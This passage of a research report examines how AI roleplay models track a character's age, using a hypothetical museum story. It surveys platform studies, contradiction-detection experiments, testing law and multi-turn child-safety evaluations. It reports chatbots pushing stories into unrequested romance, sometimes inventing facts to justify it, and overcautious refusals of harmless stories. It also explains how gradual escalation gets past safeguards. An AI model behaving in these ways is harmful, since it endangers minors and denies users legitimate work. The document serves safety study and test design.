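| Overall portrayal | Continues | Stops unless the story explains the cues | Acceptable without romance |
| Total ban on child characters | Stops if Mara counts as a minor | Stops if Mara counts as a minor | Unacceptable |

A rule based on stated age is the easiest to follow. Users know what they have to write, a program can look for it, and the rule excludes no story about an adult. But it would have accepted Lucy, and it relies on a sentence that the model can lose track of in a long conversation. The model would then need a default for characters with no stated age. If the default is "adult", the rule allows a romance for someone who now seems to be in tenth grade. If it is "minor", the rule blocks most love stories between people whose ages nobody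 mentioned.

Judging by overall portrayal handles Lucy's case better and doesn't depend on any one sentence, but it is less predictable, because two careful readers can disagree about Mara. The fiction it wrongly excludes is mostly about adults whose lives resemble a teenager's, such as a thirty-year-old woman who returns to finish school and falls in love with a fellow student. A model should be able to write that romance if the story makes her age clear, so a sensible version of the rule counts the stated age as part of the portrayal. JanitorAI's version disregards the stated age and would be more likely to exclude the story.

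A total ban on characters under 18 excludes far more. It would rule out Jim Hawkins in a roleplay of *Treasure Island* and the students in a school orchestra. On Character.AI, it would also remove the many characters whom creators describe as teenagers. The advantage for a site like JanitorAI is that a ban keeps child characters out of the romantic stories adults often go there for. That reason is much weaker for a general assistant that also helps people write children's books.

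Even if a company bans all child characters, its model still has to estimate ages. Mara's age would matter as soon as her guardian's form appears, even without a romance, and mistaking her for a child could end a harmless story about a logbook.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, but make exceptions where errors are severe, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. All three apply to romance involving a minor, so a firm prohibition makes sense. The same reasoning doesn't justify a firm rule for deciding who is a minor, because every simple test considered here misclassifies some characters. Askell and colleagues also reject the idea that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe, and stopping the search for the logbook would be unhelpful without protecting anyone.

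## What studies of roleplay platforms have found

Young users of Character.AI have complained that its characters turn stories about siblings into romances, and that adult characters make advances toward the underage characters the users play. The users had not asked for romance, so a story can drift toward prohibited content because of what the model writes as well as what the user requests.

### Romance that users had not asked for

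These complaints appear in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of Character.AI's official community on Discord. The researchers analyzed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves, and half of these members gave an age between 13 and 17. They also sorted 148 posts by under-18s into themes. These posts came from channels for feedback, feature requests and stories about characters, mostly between December 2024 and March 2025.

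One user who mostly played siblings wrote that the chatbots kept steering the story toward romance and wrote the user's character as adopted. This changed a fact the user had set and made the romance easier to justify. A model could do the same with age. If the museum story turned toward romance, the model could have Mara mention that she repeated several grades and is really 19. Her age would then be stated, but the model would have invented it to make the scene acceptable.

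Other users complained that characters ignored their own descriptions. A 13-year-old wrote that every character kept getting jealous, whatever its description said. Another user said that characters in wheelchairs still walked and ran, and that blind characters could suddenly see. A character's age is also part of its description, so a model could disregard it too.

Blake and colleagues suggest that the underlying model favors romance, that it loses track of what users have specified, and that moderation has gaps. These explanations are plausible, but Discord posts can't show which is right.

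Kieserman and colleagues found similar complaints in 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities. A small group of users described characters that steered conversations into romance or sex, sometimes during family roleplays involving parents and children. One user said a character proposed immediately after a single compliment. But far more users complained about too little sexual content, often because filters had interrupted a scene.

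The two studies drew on different people, which may explain why unwanted romance is more prominent in the Discord study. Neither study can be used to estimate how often it happens, since somebody whose sibling story never turned romantic has little reason to post about it.

Kieserman and colleagues also saw one case themselves, when a researcher testing a character the team had made tried to ask its age and the conversation quickly took on intimate undertones. This is only one exchange, but the researchers knew what the user had typed, whereas a forum post may leave out what prompted the reply.

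Together, the posts and this exchange are good evidence that models sometimes start a romance on their own. They are weaker evidence about current models. Both studies collected their material before late November 2025, when Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with characters, and companies have since released many new models.

### When the model moves the story

In the museum story, the user introduced the guardian's form and the model introduced the tenth-grade class. A safety check limited to the user's messages would miss the class. Judgments of a character's age therefore have to cover the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, and a model shouldn't treat a detail as harmless just because it wrote it.

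Escalation by the model also makes it harder to infer what the user wants. Reddit users disagreed about whom to blame for unwelcome replies. Some blamed the company or the character's creator, while others asked the person chatting what they had done to make the character behave that way. Some creators added a disclaimer to the greeting saying they didn't fully control the character. If Mara and Anselm are flirting by turn 90, someone needs to check who started it before inferring much about the user's intentions.

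A model takes much less away from the user by not starting a romance than by refusing one. If it keeps looking for the logbook, the user loses nothing they asked for. One young Discord user suggested that the chatbot should ask for consent before any romance. That would have prevented many of these complaints, but it wouldn't be enough in Mara's case, because the user could agree to a romance while her age was still unclear.

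One argument against applying this restraint everywhere is that many adults enjoy a character who makes the first move. Kieserman and colleagues found that 63% of popular Character.AI descriptions set up an intimate relationship, broadly defined to include a secret crush. Restraint makes most sense when the story contains cues that a character may be a child.

### Child characters and the gray zone

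Kieserman and colleagues collected the creator-written text of 5,761,412 Character.AI chatbots between April and August 2025, starting from the site's index and following it to the creators' other work. They studied 2,468 descriptions in detail, from popular and random samples, and sorted them by the relationship each set up with the user. If a character was a minor, they assumed the relationship was not intimate unless the text implied otherwise, as some descriptions did. They classed intimacy between an adult and a minor as taboo.

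According to one study of Character.AI, the platform does not stop adults from creating a flirtatious character who is described as a child or only written like one. Character.AI prohibits child sexual abuse material, but these "child-coded" chatbots fall in a gray area that its enforcement may not reach. The study recommends safeguards when people create and publish characters, as well as moderation of the chats.

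Their direct evidence of weak enforcement is a single case. They confirmed that the site used a basic keyword filter on creators' text, yet they found a chatbot described as a pedophile, and it was still online several months after they reported it. If the company missed such an obvious case, it would probably struggle with a character who only seems young, because a keyword filter can't judge the overall impression a character gives.

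Only 344 of the 1,468 popular character descriptions that Kieserman and colleagues studied gave an age. Of those, 21% included someone between 13 and 17, which is about 72 descriptions, or 5% of the popular sample. The share in the random sample was similar, at about 4%. These figures don't support the paper's statement that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were explicitly underage-coded. Some characters with no stated age are surely written as children too, but Kieserman and colleagues didn't count them.

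Many stories about children are also ordinary, and a total ban would exclude them. A 17-year-old on Discord had built a middle-school roleplay out of nostalgia, with students, parents and other adults. A 14-year-old enjoyed playing a six-year-old who threw a cockroach at their father. One Reddit user said that talking to parent-like characters made them feel healthier.

Stricter general filters would not necessarily help either. Young users on Discord complained that the platform's filters blocked harmless fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village, while its characters still started unwanted romances.

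### One character with several ages

In an appendix, Kieserman and colleagues describe a small experiment in which they made 90 copies of one character, varying only the stated age and where it appeared. The first 40 copies included the sentence "I'm 21 years old" in the tagline, the description, the greeting or the longer definition. When the researchers asked these copies how old they were, 39 answered correctly and one declined to answer, so the model could evidently read all four fields at the start of a chat.

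The other 50 copies had conflicting ages in different fields, such as 21 in one and 61 in another. Some fields seemed to take priority in some combinations, but not consistently. The more conflicting ages a copy had, the more likely it was to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

This matters if Anselm tries to settle Mara's age by asking her within the story. If the model has conflicting information, it may make up a number, which then enters the chat history as a stated age. A later reply could rely on that number as if the user had supplied it. The model can avoid this problem by asking the user outside the story.

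The experiment tested conflicts between two numerical ages in new chats, so it can't show what a model does when a character given as 22 is placed in a tenth-grade class sixty turns later. It does suggest that, on this platform in 2025, the model had no settled rule for choosing between two ages, even when both were in its context.

### Safety scores for 3,200 characters

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, which Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented at a security conference in February 2026, is the largest test of live characters and covered far more than age. They tested 3,200 characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, choosing 100 of the most popular characters and 100 random ones on each.

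The researchers used 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a published test designed to draw harmful answers from language models in 16 categories, including fraud, privacy violations and adult content. They asked each character 50 questions, each in a new chat. A program called MD-Judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as unsafe. A character's unsafety score is the share of its answers rated unsafe, so 20 unsafe answers out of 50 would give a score of 0.4.

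The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the gap could be quite different today. Most of the questions had nothing to do with romance. The adult-content category is more relevant. In that category, Wei and colleagues counted only platforms and characters that were not supposed to produce adult content, and these still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions.

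The researchers compared each character with its platform's average to see which traits went with unsafe answers. Villains and members of criminal groups were among the least safe by occupation. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers at a rate about 13 percentage points above their platform's average, while humble and optimistic ones were about 10 points below it. Characters who disliked the user were also less safe, and popular characters did significantly worse than random ones on half the platforms. The unsafe answers extended to matters such as real-world criminal advice, though the overall pattern is not very surprising, since a model that plays a villain well will say villainous things.

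Child characters had unsafety scores almost 10 points below their platform's average, but Wei and colleagues point out that these characters have to be in the mode that excludes adult content, which is itself associated with safer answers. Teenage characters scored about the same as adults, and school students were among the ten occupations with the highest unsafety scores. If Mara is in tenth grade, she belongs with the teenagers, so we can infer little about her from the lower scores for children.

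The study found no significant relationship between a character's age and adult content specifically. Only some of each character's 50 questions concerned that subject, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model becomes more careful about sexual content whenever a character is young.

### What an F1 score of 0.81 means

Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which characters would be unsafe. The classifier used traits such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user, along with the character's popularity and whether it was in adult mode. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.81.

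F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged characters that are unsafe, and recall (R), the share of unsafe characters that the classifier flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which gives 1 for a perfect classifier and a low score if either measure is low. Suppose a platform has 100 unsafe characters, and the classifier flags 81 of them, misses the other 19, and wrongly flags 19 safe characters. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.81.

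The real task would be harder than this score suggests. The researchers labeled a character "unsafer" if its score was at least one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They left out the characters in between, but a platform would have to decide about those too. For adult content alone, the best F1 score was only 0.59.

Such a classifier could still be useful for early warnings, for instance to alert creators that a character may behave worse than they intend. It would be little help with Mara. Her description mentions ship models and dry humor, so the classifier would rate her as harmless before the chat began, and the guardian's form that appeared later would not change that rating.

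### Why direct evidence is scarce

None of these studies followed a character's age through a long conversation. Wei and colleagues started a new chat for each question so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, which makes the scores easier to interpret but means the study couldn't detect gradual drift. They suggest longer conversations as a next step.

Real conversations would be the best evidence, but they are private. Outsiders can see a character's public page, which typically has a description and a count of its chats. Kieserman and colleagues stress that a creator's text shows how the creator wants a chatbot to behave, which may differ from how it actually behaves. If Mara were a public character, her page would describe a museum guide and include nothing from turn 86.

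Even public pages can be difficult to study. Character.AI began blocking some of the researchers' requests while they collected data, and later discontinued the index they had started from. Forum posts provide some of the missing data, but people tend to post the startling part of a chat, and a screenshot of the last few turns could leave out a character's stated age.

Regulators have focused on the age of users, not characters. Kieserman and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of these platforms, amid concern about their effects on children who use them. Keeping children off a platform protects them from unwanted advances, but it doesn't help the model judge the age of a character such as Mara.

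The companies that run these services could study the problem themselves, since they can see how conversations develop. They would need to protect users' privacy, but they could publish how often a character's apparent age changes without publishing anyone's chat.

### Legal limits on testing

Researchers could avoid using private chats by writing their own test story. They might let cues about Mara's age accumulate, then propose a romance and see whether the model declines. A refusal would leave them with a harmless transcript, but if the model continues the romance, they may have produced prohibited text. The legal risk is therefore greatest with the models least likely to decline, which are also the ones that most need testing.

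The UK government acknowledges this problem in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which says that companies are legally blocked from testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, or face significant legal risk if they try. As a result, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes the government's proposed legal defense for authorized testers, which also covers extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

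The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. But its passage did not by itself make testing legal. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the defense as a power for a minister to permit relevant organizations to test. Under the plan in the memorandum, the minister would first make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, and could then authorize particular testers, attach conditions and charge fees. Testers who broke the conditions could be fined. *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now*, a summary by the law firm DWF, cautions that the Act is not fully in force and that some provisions depend on further regulations.

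The British reforms are also mostly about pictures. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offense of making or possessing a tool designed to generate abuse images of children. Its published text marks this offense as not yet in force. The memorandum links the offenses covered by the testing defense to the law on prohibited images, so the defense may offer little to someone testing a written roleplay. Such a tester may also need it less, since English law on prose is aimed mainly at publishers.

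In the United States, a researcher could argue that a test transcript has the serious scientific value that obscenity law protects, but a prosecutor or court would have to agree. The New South Wales defense for approved research gives researchers more certainty once they have approval. These differences make it hard for researchers in several countries to run the same test, and a cautious university might well decline to run it.

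Researchers could test part of this question without producing prohibited text. They could keep the museum story free of romance, let the cues accumulate and then ask the model how old Mara probably is and why. The test would show whether the model had detected the conflict between "22" and the tenth-grade class, though a model could estimate Mara's age correctly and still write the romance.

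## Experiments on whether models notice contradictions in long texts

When the model wrote the line about Mara's tenth-grade class, the program had not yet summarized the early turns, so the sentence giving her age as 22 was still in the context window. Even if that line didn't contradict her age, models sometimes contradict facts they can still read. Researchers have studied this with plot holes, math problems and political opinions, but not with the ages of characters in a roleplay.

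### Contradictions in stories that models write

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had 21 systems write stories from 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then searched the stories for contradictions and quoted both conflicting passages for each one. GPT-5 did best, with about one contradiction per 90,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one per 19,000 words, and the weakest system's rate was more than thirty times GPT-5's. Companies have since released better models, so current rates may well be lower.

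Most of the contradictions concerned facts and details or the timeline, and a character's age involves both. They tended to appear around the middle of a story and mostly contradicted facts from the first third. Their number grew roughly in proportion to the story's length. A roleplay that runs to hundreds of turns therefore gives a model many chances to contradict an age stated in the first message.

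The true rates are probably higher than these figures. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, their checker found only 55% of them, although 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional novelists found 17%. They earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so a more careful reader would probably have found more. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a human reviewer who skims a long chat will notice that a character's age has changed.

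The checker also counted every contradiction as a mistake, including deliberate twists. The models wrote these stories alone, so the results don't show how a model would respond if a user introduced the conflicting detail, as happened with the guardian's form.

### Five steps from reading a detail to changing a reply

To act on the conflict about Mara's age, a model has to find both passages, link them to Mara, infer an age from the school year, recognize that the two ages conflict, and change its reply accordingly. If it fails at any one of these steps, it won't act on the conflict.

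Finding the passages is hard because a model writing about a missing logbook on turn 85 has little reason to check the first message. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) includes a similar search task, with 2,500 statements across 700 memos, 15 of which contain a conflicting claim. In one example, one memo names the teacher of an algebra course, another gives that teacher a Monday morning slot, and a third puts the course's teacher on Friday afternoon. None of the memos looks wrong by itself. The efficient approach is to read everything once and organize the statements into a table of who does what. A roleplay program could similarly keep a list of what the story has established about each character.

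Linking is probably the easiest step. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) found that even very small models beat people at tracking where characters had put objects in short stories. But those stories described each object's movements explicitly. If a story hasn't established whether Mara attends the tenth-grade class or leads it, a model can't determine that through tracking alone.

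*S-VoCAL* (Berthe-Pardo, Michel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how well models infer a character's age. The researchers wanted to help audiobook producers choose suitable voices, so they had two small models sort characters from older novels into children, teenagers, adults and seniors. The models worked from retrieved passages, including the ten most relevant to the character's age. Their average F1 scores across the four groups, weighted by group size, were 0.78 and 0.80. Answering "adult" every time would have scored 0.66, because most of the characters were adults.

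Two annotators who labeled the same 293 characters agreed least about teenagers. Their agreement was 0.44 for teenagers, compared with 0.90 for adults. The sample included only ten teenagers, so the 0.44 is a rough figure, but it makes sense that readers disagree most about characters close to adulthood.

Berthe-Pardo and colleagues also reported a more lenient score that gave 80% credit for choosing a neighboring age group, and both models did much better on it. Partial credit is reasonable for audiobooks, where nobody minds much if a 17-year-old sounds 20, but for a rule about romance, mistaking a teenager for an adult is the most serious error a model can make. The novels are also famous enough that the models may have remembered some characters from training. The dataset gives each character one fixed age, so it doesn't test whether a model can revise an estimate.

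Newer models can also struggle to estimate ages, at least for real people. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers and asked who had written each. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time when it could choose from a list of the writers' ages and genders. Without the list, it gave a roughly correct age for the 17-year-old in only 26% of trials, and the best model did so in 33%. For most of the models, stated confidence didn't predict whether the answer was right. Lee deliberately chose writers who defied expectations, so these scores are little evidence of typical accuracy. A school year is also much better evidence of age than a writing style. But the scores are a good reason not to test age judgments with multiple-choice questions.

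Recognizing the conflict takes further reasoning. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls a conflict explicit if a reader needs at most one inference to detect it, and implicit if it takes more. "Mara is 22" and "Mara is 15" conflict explicitly. The conflict between "22" and the tenth-grade class is implicit, because a model has to infer both that Mara attends the class and how old that would make her.

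The user may also change a fact openly. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) separates these open revisions from unannounced conflicts. If the user writes, "Let's make Mara 30 instead," the model can adopt the new age. An unannounced conflict is harder because the model also has to decide which detail to accept. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether models recognize outdated memories, defines such a conflict as a new observation that makes an earlier belief invalid. That definition works well for facts about a user's life, such as where they live, but in a story the newer line may be the mistake.

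Even a model that recognizes a conflict may not act on it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. In Mara's case, a model could reason that tenth grade is odd for a 22-year-old and then continue the roleplay without addressing it.

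*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a related failure in which a model acknowledges new evidence but still bases its answer on the old assumption. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models struggled to correct their own errors unaided but could often fix an error when given its location. A program that showed the model "22" and the tenth-grade line side by side would therefore probably work better than a general instruction to watch for inconsistencies.

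### Searching for planted plot holes

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) tested whether older models notice when later passages of a story contradict earlier facts. The method divides a story into three acts, lists the facts in the first act and picks one that is moderately important to the plot. A model rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. The method then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

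In the museum story, this method could make Mara a 22-year-old guide in the first act and a schoolgirl in the next two. Human readers checked every altered story and accepted 207 of about 300. The researchers added 207 unaltered stories for comparison, so a model that guessed at random whether a story had a plot hole would be right half the time.

The stories averaged 731 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 76% correctly, the same share as a group of English majors, but several other models did little better than guessing. On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model classified only 61% correctly. Giving models more time to reason mostly didn't help. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. But even the longer stories were short compared with a roleplay of several hundred turns.

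Ahuja and colleagues also tested a simple program that checked pairs of sentences for contradictions. It was right only 53% of the time, because two sentences can seem to conflict in isolation but fit together in the story. Similarly, a filter that searched for adult ages and school years in the same chat would flag Mara even if the story had already explained that she leads the class.

Human readers mostly overlooked details, while models also raised false alarms, for instance by treating a character's bluff as a plot hole or misjudging how much time had passed. If Mara, who is 22, jokes to a ticket clerk that she is 15 and would like the child's fare, a model that misses the joke might treat her as a minor for the rest of the story and refuse requests unnecessarily.

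The models in the experiment had instructions to look for an error, but nobody in a roleplay asks the model to check Mara's age. A model that can find a plot hole on request may still miss one while writing dialogue, so these scores probably overstate how often the same models would notice a contradiction unprompted.

Ahuja and colleagues then ran their best detector on text that models had written. It flagged plot holes in 31% of a set of original fairy tales and in at least 45% of each model's summaries of them. When models retold classic tales in a modern setting, the rate rose from 14% for the originals to between 27% and 53%. Some of these were surely false alarms, and the summaries' shorter length could also have affected the detector.

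In one clear example, a dragon is in a year-long sleep when its brothers wake it, and it then chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. A summary of Mara's story could similarly keep the tenth-grade class but omit that the scene was a flashback, creating a contradiction that wasn't in the original.

### Information that arrives in pieces

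In a roleplay, facts about a character arrive over many turns, and models do worse when they receive information this way than when they get it all at once. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving math problems and summarizing documents, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

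Scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instructions. When the researchers gave a model all the pieces together as a list, it kept about 95% of its original performance, so most of the drop came from spreading the information over several turns rather than from the rewording. Even two turns were enough to lower scores.

In one of the math problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered three hours. The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 an hour. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. The models also gave more weight to the first and last turns than to those in between.

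Mara's case differs slightly from the snowball problem, which contains no contradiction and where the model's only mistake is to answer before it has all the facts. The user stated Mara's age, so the model was right to accept it. But by turn 85 the model has written dozens of replies in which she behaves like an adult colleague. If it relies on its own earlier text, one remark about a class may not outweigh those replies.

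The same tendency can cause errors about adult characters. If the model concludes that Mara is a child when the guardian's form appears, it may keep treating her as one even after the user explains that the museum's insurer requires a signature for everyone. A model that doesn't revise its early judgments will miss some children and refuse some stories about adults.

Performance also became much less consistent when information arrived in pieces. The models' best runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. A model might notice the conflict about Mara in one run and miss it in the next, even with identical messages from the user, so a single successful test would be weak evidence that it will notice reliably.

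Restating the facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions and 59 when they came in pieces. Repeating all the pieces in one final message raised the lower score to 77, while repeating everything so far on every turn raised it only to 65. A program could restate what the story has established about Mara just before the plot turns toward romance, but on this evidence the reminder would recover only part of the loss.

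Later research supports the basic finding but reports a smaller effect. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on factual questions and found that scores fell by 17% when a question arrived in pieces. The tasks were different, so the smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability, and report that a method for closing the gap recovered much of the loss. If they are right, asking the user whether Mara attends the tenth-grade class or teaches it may help more than using a more capable model.

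### Views that shift during a long exchange

A model's judgment can also change without any decisive new fact. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them debate or read at length, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases. Reading long political texts had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers and GPT-5 changed about 14%. Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, which may account for some of the smaller shifts.

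The researchers also tested the models' actions by giving them tasks in which each available action implied a position. Stated views and actions often changed by different amounts. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated view in 25% of cases and its actions in 40%. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. So a model that still says Mara is 22 may already be writing her as a schoolgirl, and asking it her age would not reveal the change.

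In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each political question from the reading material, and this made little difference. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on a small set of questions after reading the full conservative texts, and between 83% and 90% after reading them without those sentences. The overall tone of the texts seems to have mattered more than any particular statement. If stories work the same way, their atmosphere could alter a model's impression of Mara's age even if no single line does.

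It is very uncertain whether these findings apply to roleplay, because the researchers did not test creative writing. Moral and political questions also rarely have an agreed answer, while a story often states a character's age outright. The gap between what models said and what they did seems more likely to carry over than the exact percentages.

*BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision, a change of view caused by new evidence, from drift, a change without that basis. A model should revise its estimate of Mara's age downward after the tenth-grade line. It would be drifting if it later raised the estimate only because Anselm keeps talking to her as an adult.

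### A harmless test of age judgments

Most existing roleplay tests would not detect these problems. *ArcANE* (2026) points out that they treat a character as a "static target", and *PHASE-Tree* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests that use a fixed profile. A model could do well on such a test by calling Mara 22 no matter what happened in the story. *PHASE-Tree* introduces a benchmark that follows characters from television series and the Harry Potter books as they change, but it scores their next line of dialogue, not their age.

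A direct test could use ordinary, non-sexual stories like the search for the logbook. Researchers would decide each character's true age in advance. Mara would be a 22-year-old who leads a school group in some stories, and a student who lied about her age to get the job in others. A few stories should leave her age unclear, and the best answer there would be to say so.

Each story would need several versions. These could contain two, four or six age cues, placed close together or far apart, with the stated age before or after them. That makes 12 versions, plus one without cues for comparison, so 20 stories would produce 260 conversations. Because models are so inconsistent from run to run, each conversation should be repeated, perhaps ten times, as in Laban and colleagues' experiment. That would make 2,600 runs, still a tiny fraction of the total in their experiment.

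*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a test of interactive stories, keeps a numbered list of the facts each story has established. A similar list for a roleplay would record which cues about a character's age had appeared by each turn.

At several points, the researchers would ask the model how old Mara is and which passages support its answer. They should ask in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't alert the model in the original. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues for this kind of turn-by-turn measurement in tests of mental-health safety, and for checking short tests against longer conversations. Here, turn-by-turn measurement would show which cue changed the model's estimate and whether the estimate later drifted back without a reason.

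If the answer is wrong, follow-up questions could show where the model failed. It might be unable to quote the sentence that set Mara's age at 22, or it might attribute the class to another character. It might give the wrong age for a typical tenth-grader, or it might answer all of these questions correctly and still report no conflict. The researchers could also give the model the whole transcript as a single document. If it then estimated Mara's age correctly, the problem would be in following a conversation rather than in understanding the cues.

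All these questions prompt the model to consider age, which it may not do otherwise, so each story should also include a harmless scene in which age matters. For example, Anselm could mention a national election and ask Mara whether she is going to vote after work. If the model has her describe the line at the polling station, it is treating her as an adult, whatever age it gives when asked. Comparing the scene with the answer would test whether the model acts on its own estimate, without requiring any romantic content.

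The results should report separately how often the model mistook minors for adults and how often it mistook adults for minors. A single accuracy score could hide a serious weakness, since a model that called every character fifteen would never mistake a minor for an adult but would be useless for fiction. Human readers should judge the same stories too. If careful readers can't agree on a character's age, the problem may be the story rather than the model.

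## Safety tests in which a conversation escalates gradually

In Anthropic's child-safety tests without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout 84% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user worked toward harm over many turns. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, the figures were 99.98% and 100%.

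These tests are closer to Mara's story than the plot-hole experiments are, because they measure what a model writes as well as what it detects. But the simulated user seeks something harmful from the start, whereas Mara's story could gradually place her in tenth grade without anyone intending it.

### Why small steps can work where a direct request fails

If a model mainly compares each message with the previous one, every change looks minor. Suppose that new details lower a reader's estimate of Mara's age by one year every ten turns, starting from 22. She would seem to be 18 after 40 turns, 17 after 50 and 15 after 70, but a model that checks only for large changes between scenes would never find a reason to stop. Checking whether Mara is clearly an adult would give the model a reason by turn 50, because that standard stays the same however slowly the story moves.

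Earlier replies also act as precedent. A language model writes by continuing the text in front of it, and in a roleplay it wrote roughly half of that text itself. This is mostly useful, since it keeps Mara's humor dry from one scene to the next. But once the model has written something slightly doubtful, it is more likely to write something similar again. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers, which fits this explanation, although they tested tasks like math and code. Refusals also stay in the history, so precedent can make the model more cautious too.

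The model's instructions to speak as Mara can also conflict with the rule, because stopping to discuss her age interrupts a scene that the user may have spent hours on. The model may therefore put off the interruption turn after turn. Sometimes it can avoid the choice by moving the plot elsewhere, for instance by having Mara find a torn page from the logbook.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributes, because researchers can see what a model writes more easily than why.

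When a character's age is in question, a conversation can become unacceptable even if the requests don't get worse. Suppose Mara and Anselm have been courting since turn 20, when everything in the story suggested two adults, and the tenth-grade class comes up on turn 85. The romance on turn 86 may be milder than on turn 60, but it may now involve a schoolgirl. A check for increasingly romantic messages would miss this, so the model has to reconsider an existing romance whenever a new age cue appears.

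### How Anthropic tests long conversations

Anthropic's policy experts write a specification for a simulated user, describing who the user is, what they want and how they try to get it. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the user's messages to fit the specification, and the model under test replies. Anthropic grades each conversation against a set of criteria for the area of risk being tested. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Because each area has its own criteria, a score of 84% for child safety can't be compared with 84% in another area.

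This is a strict measure, since one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. That makes sense for roleplay, where a correct refusal on turn 95 does not undo a scene from turn 90. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of test results released with the model in July, describes a similar sequence. Opus 5 assumed that a user wanted to prevent abuse and gave too much detail about how abusers operate. It refused only when later messages made bad intent more apparent.

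With a simulated user, a company can repeat a test on every new model without asking a real person to hold a disturbing conversation. But the results depend on how well a model plays the user, and it may refuse to do so. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a test of medical advice, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write messages for a user seeking dangerous answers. Claude refused on 8% of second turns and 54% of fourth turns. The researchers' program sent these refusals to the model under test as if the user had written them, which made that model look safer than it was.

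Anthropic also uses a Claude model as its simulated user. Anthropic may well detect and discard such refusals, but it doesn't mention them in its description of the method. If some remained in the results, the 84% would be too high.

### The child-safety results

The table gives four models' scores from the Fable 5.1 system card. The single-request columns show how often a model's reply did not facilitate the harm the user asked for. The conversation columns show how often the model behaved appropriately throughout.

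| Model | Single requests, no system prompt | Single requests, claude.ai | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 99.89% | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |

All four models do worse in conversations without a system prompt, but the differences between the models are too small to rank them. The tests also change a little between releases. In July, Anthropic scored Fable 5 at 96% for conversations on claude.ai, and by September, after routine updates to the tests, the same model's score was 98%.

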